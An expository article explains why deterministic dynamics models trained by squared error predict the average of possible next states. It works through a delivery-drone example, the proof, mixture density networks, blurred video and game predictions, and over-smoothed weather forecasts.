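# Regression to the mean in deterministic dynamics models trained by squared error

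## Dynamics models, planning and outcomes that can go several ways

A dynamics model, also called a world model, is a learned function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to try out actions in simulation before carrying them out. A deterministic model returns a single next state, and engineers commonly train it by squared error, a loss that penalises the squared distance between the predicted next state and the one that occurred. When a state and an action can lead to several outcomes, the prediction that minimises this loss is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average, the conditional mean, may be a state that never occurs. Machine-learning researchers call this averaging regression to the mean.

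### A drone that usually flies on

A delivery drone crossing a suburb at a height of 30 metres nearly always flies on, but occasionally it falls. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone left a bottle of shampoo in a back garden near Detroit and then crashed (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). It hit power lines and a garage, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, and federal regulators opened an investigation.

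The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the drone's position, height, speed and battery charge. An action is a command, such as "forward at 10 metres per second". The next state is the same list one time step later, say five seconds. Suppose that on the fourth step of a route the drone is still at 30 metres in 98 cases out of 100 and lies on the ground in the other 2. Each of these outcomes is a branch, and a distribution whose probability is concentrated around separate branches is multimodal. The average height is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 0 = 29.4 metres, which is not the drone's height in any of the 100 cases.

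To say which actions are good, a designer attaches a number to each step, the reward. Cost is reward with the sign reversed. Let every second in the air cost 1 and a crash 1,000. A value function then estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state: a drone with 20 seconds of safe flight left has a value of −20. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard rule for valuing an action, the Bellman equation, which in simplified notation reads

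Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, R the reward, V the value function and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all possible next states. The equation computes a separate value for each next state before averaging, and this order matters for what comes later.

### How a planner uses the model

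A planner chooses actions by scoring their predicted consequences. According to Moerland and colleagues, it needs a model that gives it reversible access to the dynamics, meaning it can return to the same starting state any number of times and try a different action. A real drone can't be returned to its exact state before a fall.

The planner begins with the current state and a candidate sequence of actions, for instance eight commands that lead straight over the houses. It feeds the state and the first command into the model, feeds the predicted state back in with the second command, and continues to the end of the sequence. The resulting predicted trajectory is called a rollout. The planner adds up the costs along it, often including the value function's estimate for what comes after the last step. It does the same for other sequences and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The drone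 carries out only the first command or the first few, then measures its actual position, and the planner starts again from there. This is called replanning, and it corrects errors that build up gradually, such as sideways drift in the wind, but it can do little after a crash.

Suppose the straight route takes 40 seconds and includes the risky fourth step, where a fall would happen 20 seconds in. A detour takes 55 seconds and carries no risk. With the correct probabilities, the expected cost of the straight route is 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × (20 + 1,000) = 59.6, so the detour is better at 55. If the calculation omits the fall, the straight route looks better, at 40. The 2 per cent risk therefore changes the choice, provided that the model gives it to the planner in some usable form.

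### Deterministic, distribution, sample and expectation models

Dynamics models differ in the form of their predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes deterministic dynamics by the formula s′ = f(s, a), so the same state and action always give the same predicted next state. The formula doesn't specify which state that is when several are possible.

Other models are built for cases where several outcomes are possible. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* illustrates two of them with the sum of a dozen dice. A distribution model returns every possible sum, from 12 to 72, with its probability. A sample model returns one sum drawn according to those probabilities. A third kind, the expectation model, returns the average, 42. This is also the most likely sum for a dozen dice, so the average represents the distribution fairly well. For a single die the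 average is 3.5, which is not a possible roll, and the drone is in the same situation.

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares the drawbacks of the three kinds of model. If the state consists of m numbers, the average of a full distribution takes m numbers, its second moment m × m and its third m × m × m, so learning an arbitrary distribution soon becomes impractical. A sample model produces something no bigger than one state, but the planner has to draw many samples to learn what might happen. In the drone example, ten draws miss a fall that has a 2 per cent chance of happening about 82 per cent of the time, and even a hundred draws miss it about 13 per cent of the time. An expectation model is compact and needs no repeated draws, but it loses information about which features occur together. In an example from the paper, two yes-or-no features each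 occur half the time and never occur together. The expectation model returns 0.5 for each, which doesn't show that they exclude each other. The designer can recover this information by adding a third feature that records whether both are present, which suggests that the loss depends on how the state is described.

Training a deterministic model by squared error therefore makes it approximate an expectation model, which returns the average of the possible next states, even if its builders want the likeliest one. The two differ only when more than one outcome is possible. Deterministic models trained this way are common in current systems. Many recent models work on latent states, which are learned vectors that stand for an observation such as a camera image. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) report in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* that the ones that predict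 the features of pretrained image encoders remain largely deterministic.

### Why the same input can have several outcomes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) lists three sources of branching: an environment may be inherently stochastic, partially observed, or so large and complex that it appears stochastic to a finite agent. For the drone, these are gusts, hidden faults and missing cables, respectively.

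Gusts are an example of real randomness, because no measurement taken before the step, or at least none that is practical, can determine whether one will arrive. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of modified Atari games, includes the same kind of randomness by design. In its version of Breakout, where a ball knocks out blocks, the ball has a 0.15 probability of bouncing off a block without destroying it, whatever the player does.

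A hidden variable is a fact that determines the outcome but is missing from the state. The usual example is another person's intentions. *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) contrasts the path of a falling object, which gravity fixes, with the behaviour of another car on the road, which the paper treats as stochastic. The other driver may know whether the car is about to turn, but the observer's sensors do not detect this. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) describes two Amazon test drones whose software shut off their motors in mid-air, at 217 and 183 feet. Faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance by laser, had indicated a landing. If a model's state omits the condition of the lidar, its input just before such a failure can be identical to its input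 on an ordinary flight.

Suppose the drone's camera does pick up the cables, but the latent state keeps only position, height and speed. Flights towards a cable and flights through clear air can then have the same latent state. The older survey *Reinforcement Learning* treats "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state" as two names for one problem, and they do affect the planner in the same way. Barsainyan and colleagues separate them because they have different solutions. Better feature extraction can recover a cable that is in the image, but recovering a variable that no sensor recorded requires other information, which a history of earlier observations sometimes provides.

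Wan and colleagues derive a formula in which the best expectation model weights each merged situation by how often the behaviour that produced the training data visited it. The probability of a fall therefore depends partly on the test programme. If 4 in 100 of the situations that share the drone's description contain a cable, and the drone hits the cable in half of those, the probability is 2 per cent. If the data come from routes where cables are twice as common, it is 4 per cent for the same description and command. If the routes have no cables, the fall is absent from the training data.

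From the data alone these causes can be impossible to tell apart. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of the next state, given an observation o and an action, into two terms:

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[ Var[s′ | s, a] ] + Var[ E[s′ | s, a] ].

The averages on the right run over the true states s compatible with o. The first term is the randomness that would remain if one knew the true state, and the second comes from not knowing it. The drone's height has a variance of 30² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 17.64 square metres. All of this variance belongs to the first term if gusts cause every fall, and to the second if every fall comes from a hidden fault that always causes one. Either way, the records contain 98 flights at 30 metres for every 2 on the ground, and a squared-error model fitted to them predicts 29.4 metres.

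*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and lists hidden intent, interaction noise and an unobserved variable as possible reasons. In each case, the average of the two routes runs through the obstacle. The reason matters more to an engineer deciding what to fix, since a new sensor can reveal a hidden fault but does nothing about gusts.

Two other problems are easy to confuse with branching. The first is a shortage of data. A model trained on few flights may predict badly even where only one outcome is possible. More flights will help with that, but they won't remove the uncertainty caused by a gust of wind. Moerland and colleagues use the standard terms, calling uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if not. The second problem is change over time. If a drone's motors wear, the same state and command lead to one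 result in spring and a different one in autumn, and a model fitted to the pooled records will average the two as though either could happen at any time.

### Two meanings of "regression to the mean"

The term "regression to the mean" has an older meaning in statistics, which is still in use. When chance contributes to an extreme measurement, the next measurement tends to be less extreme, whether or not a learned model is involved. Francis Galton reported in 1885 that the children of very tall or very short parents tended to be closer to average height than their parents were. Similarly, the drone with the most near misses in a fleet one month will probably have fewer the next, even if nobody repairs anything.

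Machine learning uses the phrase for a property of predictions. *Inversion by Direct Iteration*, a paper on image restoration, applies it to the case where many sharp images could have produced the same degraded one. A model trained to restore the image in a single step then tends to output an aggregate of them all, which lacks detail. The same problem arises in dynamics models when several next states are possible. Galton's mean is the average of a whole population, whereas a squared-error dynamics model returns the average of the next states possible from one particular state and action, not the average of all flights. If only one next state is possible, the model returns that state.

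The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is provably the mean of the possible outcomes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for planning. Huang warns that a rare but important failure may disappear in a mean prediction, while Wan and colleagues prove that planning with the mean loses nothing when the value function is linear in the features that describe the state.

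## Why squared error produces the average next state

Let f be the state that a deterministic model predicts for a given state s and action a, and let s′ be the state that follows. The squared error, ‖s′ − f‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the components of s′ and f. The f with the smallest average error is the conditional mean of s′ given s and a.

### Splitting the error into distance and variance

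Write m for the conditional mean, E[s′ | s, a]. The proof adds m to the prediction error and subtracts it again:

s′ − f = (s′ − m) + (m − f).

Squaring both sides gives

‖s′ − f‖² = ‖s′ − m‖² + 2 (s′ − m) · (m − f) + ‖m − f‖².

Now average over the possible next states. The vector m − f stays constant, because s and a fix both m and f. The average of s′ − m is zero, because m is the average of s′. The product in the middle therefore drops out, which leaves

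E‖s′ − f‖² = ‖f − m‖² + E‖s′ − m‖².

The term E‖s′ − m‖² is the variance of the next state and doesn't depend on the prediction f. The squared distance ‖f − m‖² is zero when f equals m and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is m.

For the drone with the 2 per cent risk, a prediction of 29.4 metres has an average squared error of 17.64 square metres, which is the variance. A prediction of 30 metres is right in 98 flights out of 100, but its average squared error is higher, at 0.02 × 30² = 18 square metres, which is 17.64 + 0.6². Over 100 flights, lowering the prediction from 30 to 29.4 metres adds about 35 to the total squared error for the 98 ordinary flights and takes about 71 off the total for the two falls.

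The gain is only 2 per cent of the loss. In general, if a branch has probability p and is a distance d from the usual outcome, ignoring it adds p²d² to a variance of p(1 − p)d², a relative increase of p/(1 − p). For a fall with a probability of one in a thousand, the increase is 0.1 per cent, which an engineer watching the training loss would probably not notice.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Shalizi (2024) notes in the textbook chapter *Regression* that the noise may differ from one input to another and that the input need not cause the output. The result does require a flexible model. The total loss is an average over all states and actions, so a network that can set its output separately for each state-action pair minimizes the loss by returning the conditional mean everywhere. A less flexible network gets only as close to the conditional mean as its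 form allows.

The same algebra holds for latent states. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states the result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the learned vector of a missing or future observation instead of its pixels. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) contains the add-and-subtract proof for such models. However, Dinh and Vo (2026) point out in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that the variance is irreducible only while the latent states stay fixed. If the encoder that produces them is still learning, training can also lower the loss by moving the vectors of different outcomes closer together. A drone model could remove the variance between flying and lying on the ground by giving both the same latent state, but that state would then contain no information about crashes.

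Dinh and Vo tested this idea by training a text model of this kind on 100,000 sentences and an image model on 100,000 pictures under matched conditions. The text model's vectors collapsed towards one another, but the image model's did not. They explain this difference by noting that a missing word often has many valid replacements, while the surrounding picture largely determines a missing patch. The experiment provides little direct evidence about dynamics models, and they chose a training schedule that made the collapse slow enough to follow. But it shows that the loss on an ambiguous target can fall without prediction improving.

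### Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose that a model predicts a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on f, with the same standard deviation σ for every number in the state and for every input. If the state consists of d numbers, the negative logarithm of the probability density is

−log p(s′) = ‖s′ − f‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²).

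With σ fixed, the second term is constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the first. The f that makes the data most probable is therefore the one that minimises squared error. Huang (2026) restates this for latent prediction in *VJEPA* and uses it to argue that deterministic JEPAs already contain a probabilistic model, though a very simple one.

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) gives this argument, which was already familiar in neural network research, and also shows that the best value of σ² is the average squared error left over after training, taken over all the data. Suppose that one step in ten carries the 2 per cent risk of a fall and the other nine have certain outcomes. The leftover error is then 1.76 square metres, so the implied Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.3 metres at every step, which is too wide for the nine safe steps and too narrow for the risky one.

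Bishop points out that least squares doesn't require Gaussian data, but it doesn't distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and overall variance. For a Gaussian, the mean is also the median and the most probable value. When there are two branches, these three values can be far apart.

### Two branches at +1 and −1

In a 2017 paper, Moerland and colleagues built a test function with one input x and one outcome y. For x below −0.3, y is always near 2.5. For x between −0.3 and 0.3, y is near 4x with probability 0.2 and near −4x with probability 0.8. For x above 0.3, y falls near one of three branches. Each branch has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

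At x = 0.25 the two branches are at +1 and −1, so the conditional mean is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The nearer branch is 0.4 away, or four standard deviations of the noise. Only about one outcome in a thousand falls within 0.1 of −0.6, and the probability density there is about 3,000 times lower than at −1. Moerland and colleagues trained a network on this function by squared error, and it returned the conditional mean.

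The mean is more misleading when the branches are farther apart. It equals −2.4x throughout the middle region, so it is 1.6|x| away from the common branch at −4x. When |x| is below about 0.06, this distance is smaller than the noise, and the mean is a reasonable prediction. The branch probabilities are the same at x = 0.05 as at x = 0.25, but averaging loses very little at x = 0.05.

### Other losses on the same numbers

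The median, the value with half the outcomes on either side, minimises the expected absolute error |y − f|. Raising f by a tiny amount reduces the error by that amount for every outcome above f and increases it by the same amount for every outcome below, so the two effects cancel when the outcomes split evenly. At x = 0.25 the median is −0.97, almost on the common branch.

The rarer branch moves the median by only 0.03, however far away that branch lies. If it were at +100 instead of +1, the median would still be −0.97, while the mean would rise to 19.2. For the drone, the median height is 30 metres whether the probability of a fall is 2 per cent or 40 per cent. Training by absolute error therefore predicts a height that actually occurs but doesn't reflect the possibility of a fall. Training by squared error does reflect it, but when the probability is 2 per cent, the predicted height is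 only 0.6 metres lower, and a drone at 29.4 metres appears to be flying normally.

The median doesn't always land on a branch either. At x = 0.5, the three branches of the test function are near −0.3, 1.25 and 5.4, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Half of the outcomes are near −0.3, so almost any prediction between −0.3 and 1.25 has the same average absolute error. The exact median, about 0.48, falls in the empty space between the lower two branches, and the mean, about 1.7, falls between the upper two. When a state consists of several numbers, taking the median of each can also produce a combination that never occurs. If the possible next states are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), all equally likely, the separate medians are (1, 1, 1).

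JEPAs often use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Song and colleagues note that for vectors of length one, the best prediction is then the conditional mean, rescaled to length one. If two possible vectors are at right angles and have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this prediction points 14 degrees away from the likelier one. If they are opposite and equally likely, the mean is zero and has no direction. More generally, they argue that changing the loss changes how a single prediction summarizes the possible outcomes, but that no such loss lets one point represent each of several separate outcomes.

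The model can instead predict a variance v along with a centre μ, and be trained by the Gaussian likelihood. Apart from a constant, the loss is (y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log v. For any fixed v this is squared error again, so the best centre is still the mean, −0.6. The best v is the variance of the outcomes around that centre, 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.65, or a standard deviation of 0.81. The fitted Gaussian is wider but still has a single peak at −0.6. It gives a probability of about 10 per cent to outcomes within 0.1 of −0.6, a hundred times the true figure. About 95 per cent of the real outcomes lie within 0.2 of a branch, but the fitted Gaussian puts only 20 per cent there.

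A single Gaussian represents a rare event even less accurately. The fitted Gaussian for the drone's height has a mean of 29.4 metres and a standard deviation of 4.2 metres. The ground is seven standard deviations below the mean, so the model puts the chance of a fall at about one in a trillion instead of one in fifty. It also gives a 44 per cent chance that the drone climbs above 30 metres, which never happens. If the noise around each branch is negligible, a branch with probability p lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distance between the branches, so a single Gaussian rules out a crash more firmly the rarer it is. A designer can still see from the variance that something about this step is uncertain, and a planner could use that as a reason for caution, but the variance doesn't indicate that the danger is below the drone and not above it.

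### What changes with finite data

The derivation averages over all possible next states, whereas training averages over the recorded ones. Suppose that a fall has a probability of 0.001 and that the training data contain 1,000 flights from the same state with the same command. The probability that none of the drones fell is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In that case the recorded average is 30 metres, without even a small dip to indicate the risk of a fall. The probability that exactly one fell is also 37 per cent, and the recorded average is then the correct 29.97 metres. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases two or more fell, so the recorded fraction of falls is at least twice the true probability.

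It takes about 3,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one fall, and about 100,000 to bring the typical error in the estimated probability of a fall down to a tenth of the true value. This limit applies to any model that learns only from the records. If 1,000 flights include no crash, neither a distribution model nor a deterministic one can learn about crashes from them. A better loss helps only with outcomes that appear in the data, so the case against squared error is weaker for very rare failures. To model those failures, engineers would have to collect crashes deliberately, for instance in simulation, or build in knowledge of them by hand.

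Real data also never contain 1,000 flights from exactly the same state. Shalizi explains that when inputs are continuous, the chance of recording the same value twice is zero, so any method has to interpolate between data points and smooth over them. A network flexible enough to fit every record exactly would return each flight's own outcome instead of an average, including ground level at the one input where a drone fell, and it would predict new flights poorly. Designers prevent this by limiting the network's complexity or stopping its training early, which makes the network average over neighbouring inputs as well as over branches. If the 2 per cent risk exists only near a power line, and the network pools each flight there with nine flights from elsewhere, the predicted dip shrinks from 0.6 metres to 0.06.

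This kind of smoothing can even reduce squared error on new data. In one of Shalizi's examples, the true function is a flat line with a ripple of height 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 observations, a plain average predicted new data slightly better than a fit that used the correct formula for the ripple, with a typical error of 0.54 against 0.55. The dip left by a rare crash is also small compared with the variation around it, so a designer who picks the model with the lowest error on held-out flights may well pick one that has smoothed the dip away.

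### Bishop's 1994 report

In the neural network literature, the warning about averaged predictions goes back at least to Bishop's February 1994 report from Aston University. Bishop wrote, "The average of several solutions is not necessarily itself a solution". Huang credits the report in *MDN-VJEPA*, whose proposed model derives from Bishop's.

Bishop generated 1,000 points from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), plus a little noise, and trained a network by squared error to predict x from t. Each t has only one x apart from the noise, and a network with five hidden units fitted the data very well. Bishop then swapped the two columns and trained a network to predict t from x. Middling values of x each have three possible values of t, and the best fit was poor even with 20 hidden units and careful tuning. Both networks were trained on the same points, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

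The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two links, whose hand can reach many positions with the elbow either up or down. The network received the hand's position and had to return the two joint angles. Averaging an elbow-up solution with its elbow-down counterpart always gives a straight elbow, so in the region with two solutions the arm stretched to its full length and overshot the target. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units performed about the same. The typical positioning error was 0.0578, for an arm of total length 1.

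Bishop's remedy was the mixture density network, which outputs the probabilities, centres and widths of several Gaussians instead of a single point. For the function of Moerland and colleagues at x = 0.25, two Gaussians are enough, one at −1 with weight 0.8 and one at +1 with weight 0.2. On the robot arm, a version with two Gaussians cut the positioning error to 0.0053, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The network needs at least as many Gaussians as there are branches, though extra ones did no noticeable harm in Bishop's preliminary tests.

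Moerland and colleagues doubted that Gaussian models would work for large states. They argued that a Gaussian that records how all the numbers in the state vary together needs too many parameters, that a simpler one loses this information, and that mixtures are tedious to train. Bishop noted that a mixture of enough simple Gaussians can in principle approximate any distribution, which would recover the lost information, but the number required may be very large when a state has hundreds of dimensions.

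Bishop made an exception for classification, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average of these targets is the probability of each class, which is what we need to make a decision. If the drone's state included an entry that is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, a model trained by squared error would predict 0.02 for that entry, the probability of a crash, and 29.4 metres for the height.

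## Where the averaging has been observed

The proof that squared error leads to the conditional mean assumes a network at the exact minimum of its loss. Real networks stop short of that minimum, so only experiments can show how much they average in practice. Researchers have looked for the effect in predictions alone, without a planner, in settings from a function of one variable to the global atmosphere.

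### Ghosts at a junction

Moerland and colleagues found that a network trained with squared error returned the conditional mean on their test function. To fix this, they tried giving a network random numbers as an extra input, so that it could turn different numbers into different outcomes, but it failed to converge. The random number in each training example is unrelated to the outcome, so using it probably did little to reduce the network's error.

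Three other models solved this problem with variational inference. During training, a second network encodes the actual outcome in a latent variable, and the predictor learns which outcome each value of that variable represents. At prediction time, the model draws the variable at random. These models reproduced the separate branches, and where the function has only one outcome, they ignored the random variable and predicted that outcome. Their negative log-likelihood on test data, for which lower is better, was between −0.48 and −0.29, compared with 4.49 for the network with the random input.

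The same paper includes a game on a 7 by 7 grid in which the player's moves always succeed and two ghosts move at random. One ghost picks any open direction with equal probability, and the other goes left or right with probability 0.4 each and up or down with probability 0.1 each. Moerland and colleagues report results only for the variational models on this game, so it gives no direct evidence of averaging. Those models spread their predictions for the ghosts over several cells and placed the player in exactly one. A network trained by squared error would be trained toward the average next state. In an open cell, the average move of either ghost is zero, so that state shows the ghost standing still, even though the ghosts always move.

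*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) trained a network to predict the next frame of a game from the last few frames and the player's action. It learned by squared error from about 500,000 frames per game, and its predictions looked reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. Moerland and colleagues give evidence from a real game in a footnote about this network. They noticed that in the published video for Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts disappear when they reach a junction in the maze. The ghosts choose a direction at random there, and the network's prediction blurs them away completely within a few frames.

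Nobody measured this, and Oh and colleagues give another reason why objects can go missing. Small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, contribute so little to the squared error that the network learns them badly. That could explain a ghost that is faint everywhere, but not one that stays visible in the corridor and disappears at the junction. The results for the submarine game Seaquest are harder to reconcile with averaging. New objects enter at random from the left or the right, and the network predicted whole objects with reasonable shapes, although often in the wrong place. The conditional mean would be a faint object on each side. Perhaps the earlier frames contained some clue to the side, or the network had not reached the minimum of its loss.

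### Blur in predicted video

At about the same time, researchers found that models trained to predict ordinary video produced blurred frames. *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) explains that a model trained with squared error predicts the average of each pixel's possible future values. If a white ball on a black background may roll left or right, the model predicts two grey balls.

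"Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error" compared networks trained with different losses to predict the next frame of sports videos from the previous four. The networks were tested on 378 clips from another collection. The main score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels that rises as the squared error falls, computed only for the parts of the picture that moved. The squared-error network reached 27.6 and an absolute-error network 28.7. The best network trained only on the sports videos reached 31.5. Its loss combined a penalty for wrong edges with an adversarial term, for which a second network is trained to distinguish predicted frames from real ones.

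Averaging alone doesn't explain these scores. The conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction, so a network that had learned it should have scored at or near the top on a measure based on squared error. Instead, the network trained on squared error scored worse than the networks trained with any other loss in the comparison, and even worse than a copy of the last input frame, which scored 28.6. Some of the blur must therefore have come from a poor fit, or from the change of videos between training and testing. The comparison also slightly favours the best network, because Mathieu and colleagues gave it extra training on larger image patches.

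Two later experiments used artificial videos, in which the experimenters controlled what was predictable. For *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017), Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues made four-frame clips in which a triangle, rectangle or circle starts in the centre of a grey picture and moves in one of eight directions, chosen at random. The first frame shows the object's shape, colour and size but gives no clue to its direction. Given only this frame, a deterministic network trained by squared error predicted the average of all the possible clips. In that average, once the object has moved clear of its starting place, it appears faintly in all eight possible positions, each an eighth of the way from grey to the object's colour.

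Babaeizadeh and colleagues compared this with their own model, which draws a latent variable at random. Nearly every clip it produced showed movement in one of the eight directions, but a few mixed two or more. They suspect that the latent codes for different directions overlapped, so some random draws fell between two codes. A model that can represent several branches may therefore still average some of them.

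In *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, Denton and Fergus (2018) used videos of handwritten digits that drift in straight lines and bounce off the edges of the picture with a random new speed and direction. Each clip therefore has both predictable and unpredictable moments. They trained a model with a random latent variable and a deterministic version of the same network without it. The deterministic network's digits stayed sharp until one of them hit a wall, and then blurred. Neither a shortage of data nor the network's design can explain the blur, because Denton and Fergus generated new training clips continuously and the same network produced sharp digits a few frames earlier.

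The other model also learned to estimate how uncertain the next frame was. When Denton and Fergus ran it on 500 clips with different digits but synchronised movements, its uncertainty rose when a digit reached a wall.

On real videos of people walking, boxing or waving, the effect was much weaker. The deterministic network made plausible-looking predictions, though it often put arms and legs in slightly wrong places. The possible positions of an arm in the next frame are close together, so averaging them causes little error. The same is true of the two branches of Moerland and colleagues' function near x = 0.

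*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) still described most deep video predictors as deterministic and regression to the mean as an open issue. Diffusion models, which generate sharp images, have since taken over much of the field. They are an unusually clean test of the averaging because their networks are also trained by squared error.

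### A blurred opponent in Boxing

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in several steps. At each step, a network estimates the clean image. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) applies this method to Atari games in DIAMOND, a world model that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the player's action.

At the first step the input is almost pure noise, so the network's best estimate is the average of all the frames that could follow. If the model stops there, it returns that average. If it removes only part of the noise and estimates again, the image is already closer to one of the possible frames, which leaves fewer possibilities to average at the next step. After a few steps the image converges on one of them. The squared-error loss is the same in both cases, so the averaging comes from making the whole prediction in one step.

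In the game Boxing, the agent controls a white fighter against a black opponent. The model receives the white fighter's actions as input, while the opponent moves unpredictably. With a single denoising step, the white fighter was sharp and the black one blurred, but both were sharp with three steps. Since the same network generates both fighters in the same image, the difference between them comes from how predictable they are.

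The paper also compares the game scores of agents trained inside the one-step and three-step models, but these scores are weak evidence about averaging, much weaker than the pictures. In Boxing, the average score was 86.9 with three steps and 41.9 with one, which could be an effect of the blur. But Breakout, whose transitions the paper describes as deterministic, showed a similar drop, from 132.5 with three steps to 50.8 with one, and in Asterix the one-step agent did better, with 6,687 points against 3,699. The one-step scores also come from a single training run per game.

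### Two branches with a known distribution

Nobody knows the true distribution of the next frame in a video, so researchers have to judge blur by eye or by indirect scores. Huang avoided this in the first experiment of *MDN-VJEPA* by choosing the distribution in advance. Each state is a pair of numbers. From each starting state, the next state falls near one of two points 2.5 apart, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.12. The starting state determines the probability of each point, and the models are never told which one was drawn.

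Huang trained three kinds of model on 6,000 examples, with five repetitions. One returned a single point and learned by squared error, another returned a single Gaussian, and the third returned a mixture of two Gaussians. To score them, Huang used the energy distance between the predicted and the true distribution:

D = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The distance was 0.87 for the single point, 0.19 for the single Gaussian and 0.002 for the mixture. The Gaussian model had slightly more parameters than the mixture (10,597 against 10,570), so the mixture's smaller distance wasn't due to a larger model.

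The figure of 0.87 needs some care because it combines two shortcomings. If both branches are equally likely and we ignore the noise, a prediction halfway between them has an energy distance of 2 × 1.25 − 1.25 = 1.25. A prediction exactly on one branch is right half the time and 2.5 away the other half, which also gives 1.25. In this case, the energy distance is the same for every point on the straight line between the branches, whether or not that point is a state that can occur.

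A model that ignores a rare branch even gets a better (lower) energy distance than one that averages over it. For the drone with a 2 per cent risk of falling from 30 metres, predicting the average of 29.4 metres gives an energy distance of 1.18, while always predicting 30 metres gives 0.024. The energy distance describes how well a model matches the bulk of the outcomes, so a designer who worries about crashes would need a different measure.

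Huang then moved the branches closer together and kept the noise the same. The energy distances for the single Gaussian and the mixture were:

| Distance between branches | In standard deviations of the noise | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20.8 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |
| 2.0 | 16.7 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 1.0 | 8.3 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
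| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |

In the last two rows the mixture has no advantage, and the small differences are within the variation between repetitions. This is expected because two equally likely bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so those rows no longer have two separate outcomes to preserve.

Increasing the noise had the same effect. With the branches 2.5 apart, raising the noise from 0.12 to 0.80 reduced the single Gaussian's distance from 0.19 to 0.014. The distance also fell, but only to about 0.16, when Huang made one branch much more likely than the other. The drone example suggests that it fell mostly because a rare branch counts for little in the score, so the decrease doesn't show that a single Gaussian represents a rare branch well.

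### Weather forecasts that lose their detail

Weather models are the largest dynamics models in which researchers have measured the averaging. They take no actions as input, but they otherwise fit the definition because they predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later as a set of about 86 million numbers, including temperature, wind and humidity. For longer forecasts, it takes its own predictions as input. In 2023, several models of this kind matched or surpassed the leading physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead.

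Forecasters noticed early on that maps from weather models trained by squared error were too smooth. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the storm Eunice in February 2022, which GraphCast's forecast from three and a half days earlier showed as too weak and too spread out. Meteorologists call the cause the double penalty. If a forecast puts the right storm in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't. A forecast with no storm gets only the first penalty.

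Subich and colleagues turn this into a short calculation. Let the true value be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the forecast can reach a correlation of only 0.6, training by squared error shrinks its variations to 60 per cent of their natural size. The error is then 0.64, against 0.80 for a forecast with variations of full size and 1 for a forecast that always predicts the average climate.

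The same reasoning applies separately to each wavelength, from patterns that span a continent to ones a few tens of kilometres across. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and every feature becomes harder as the forecast gets longer, so training should erase the smallest features first and progressively larger ones at longer lead times. As a coarse version of GraphCast trained, the size of its temperature variations at a wavelength of about 400 kilometres closely followed their correlation with the truth, as the formula requires.

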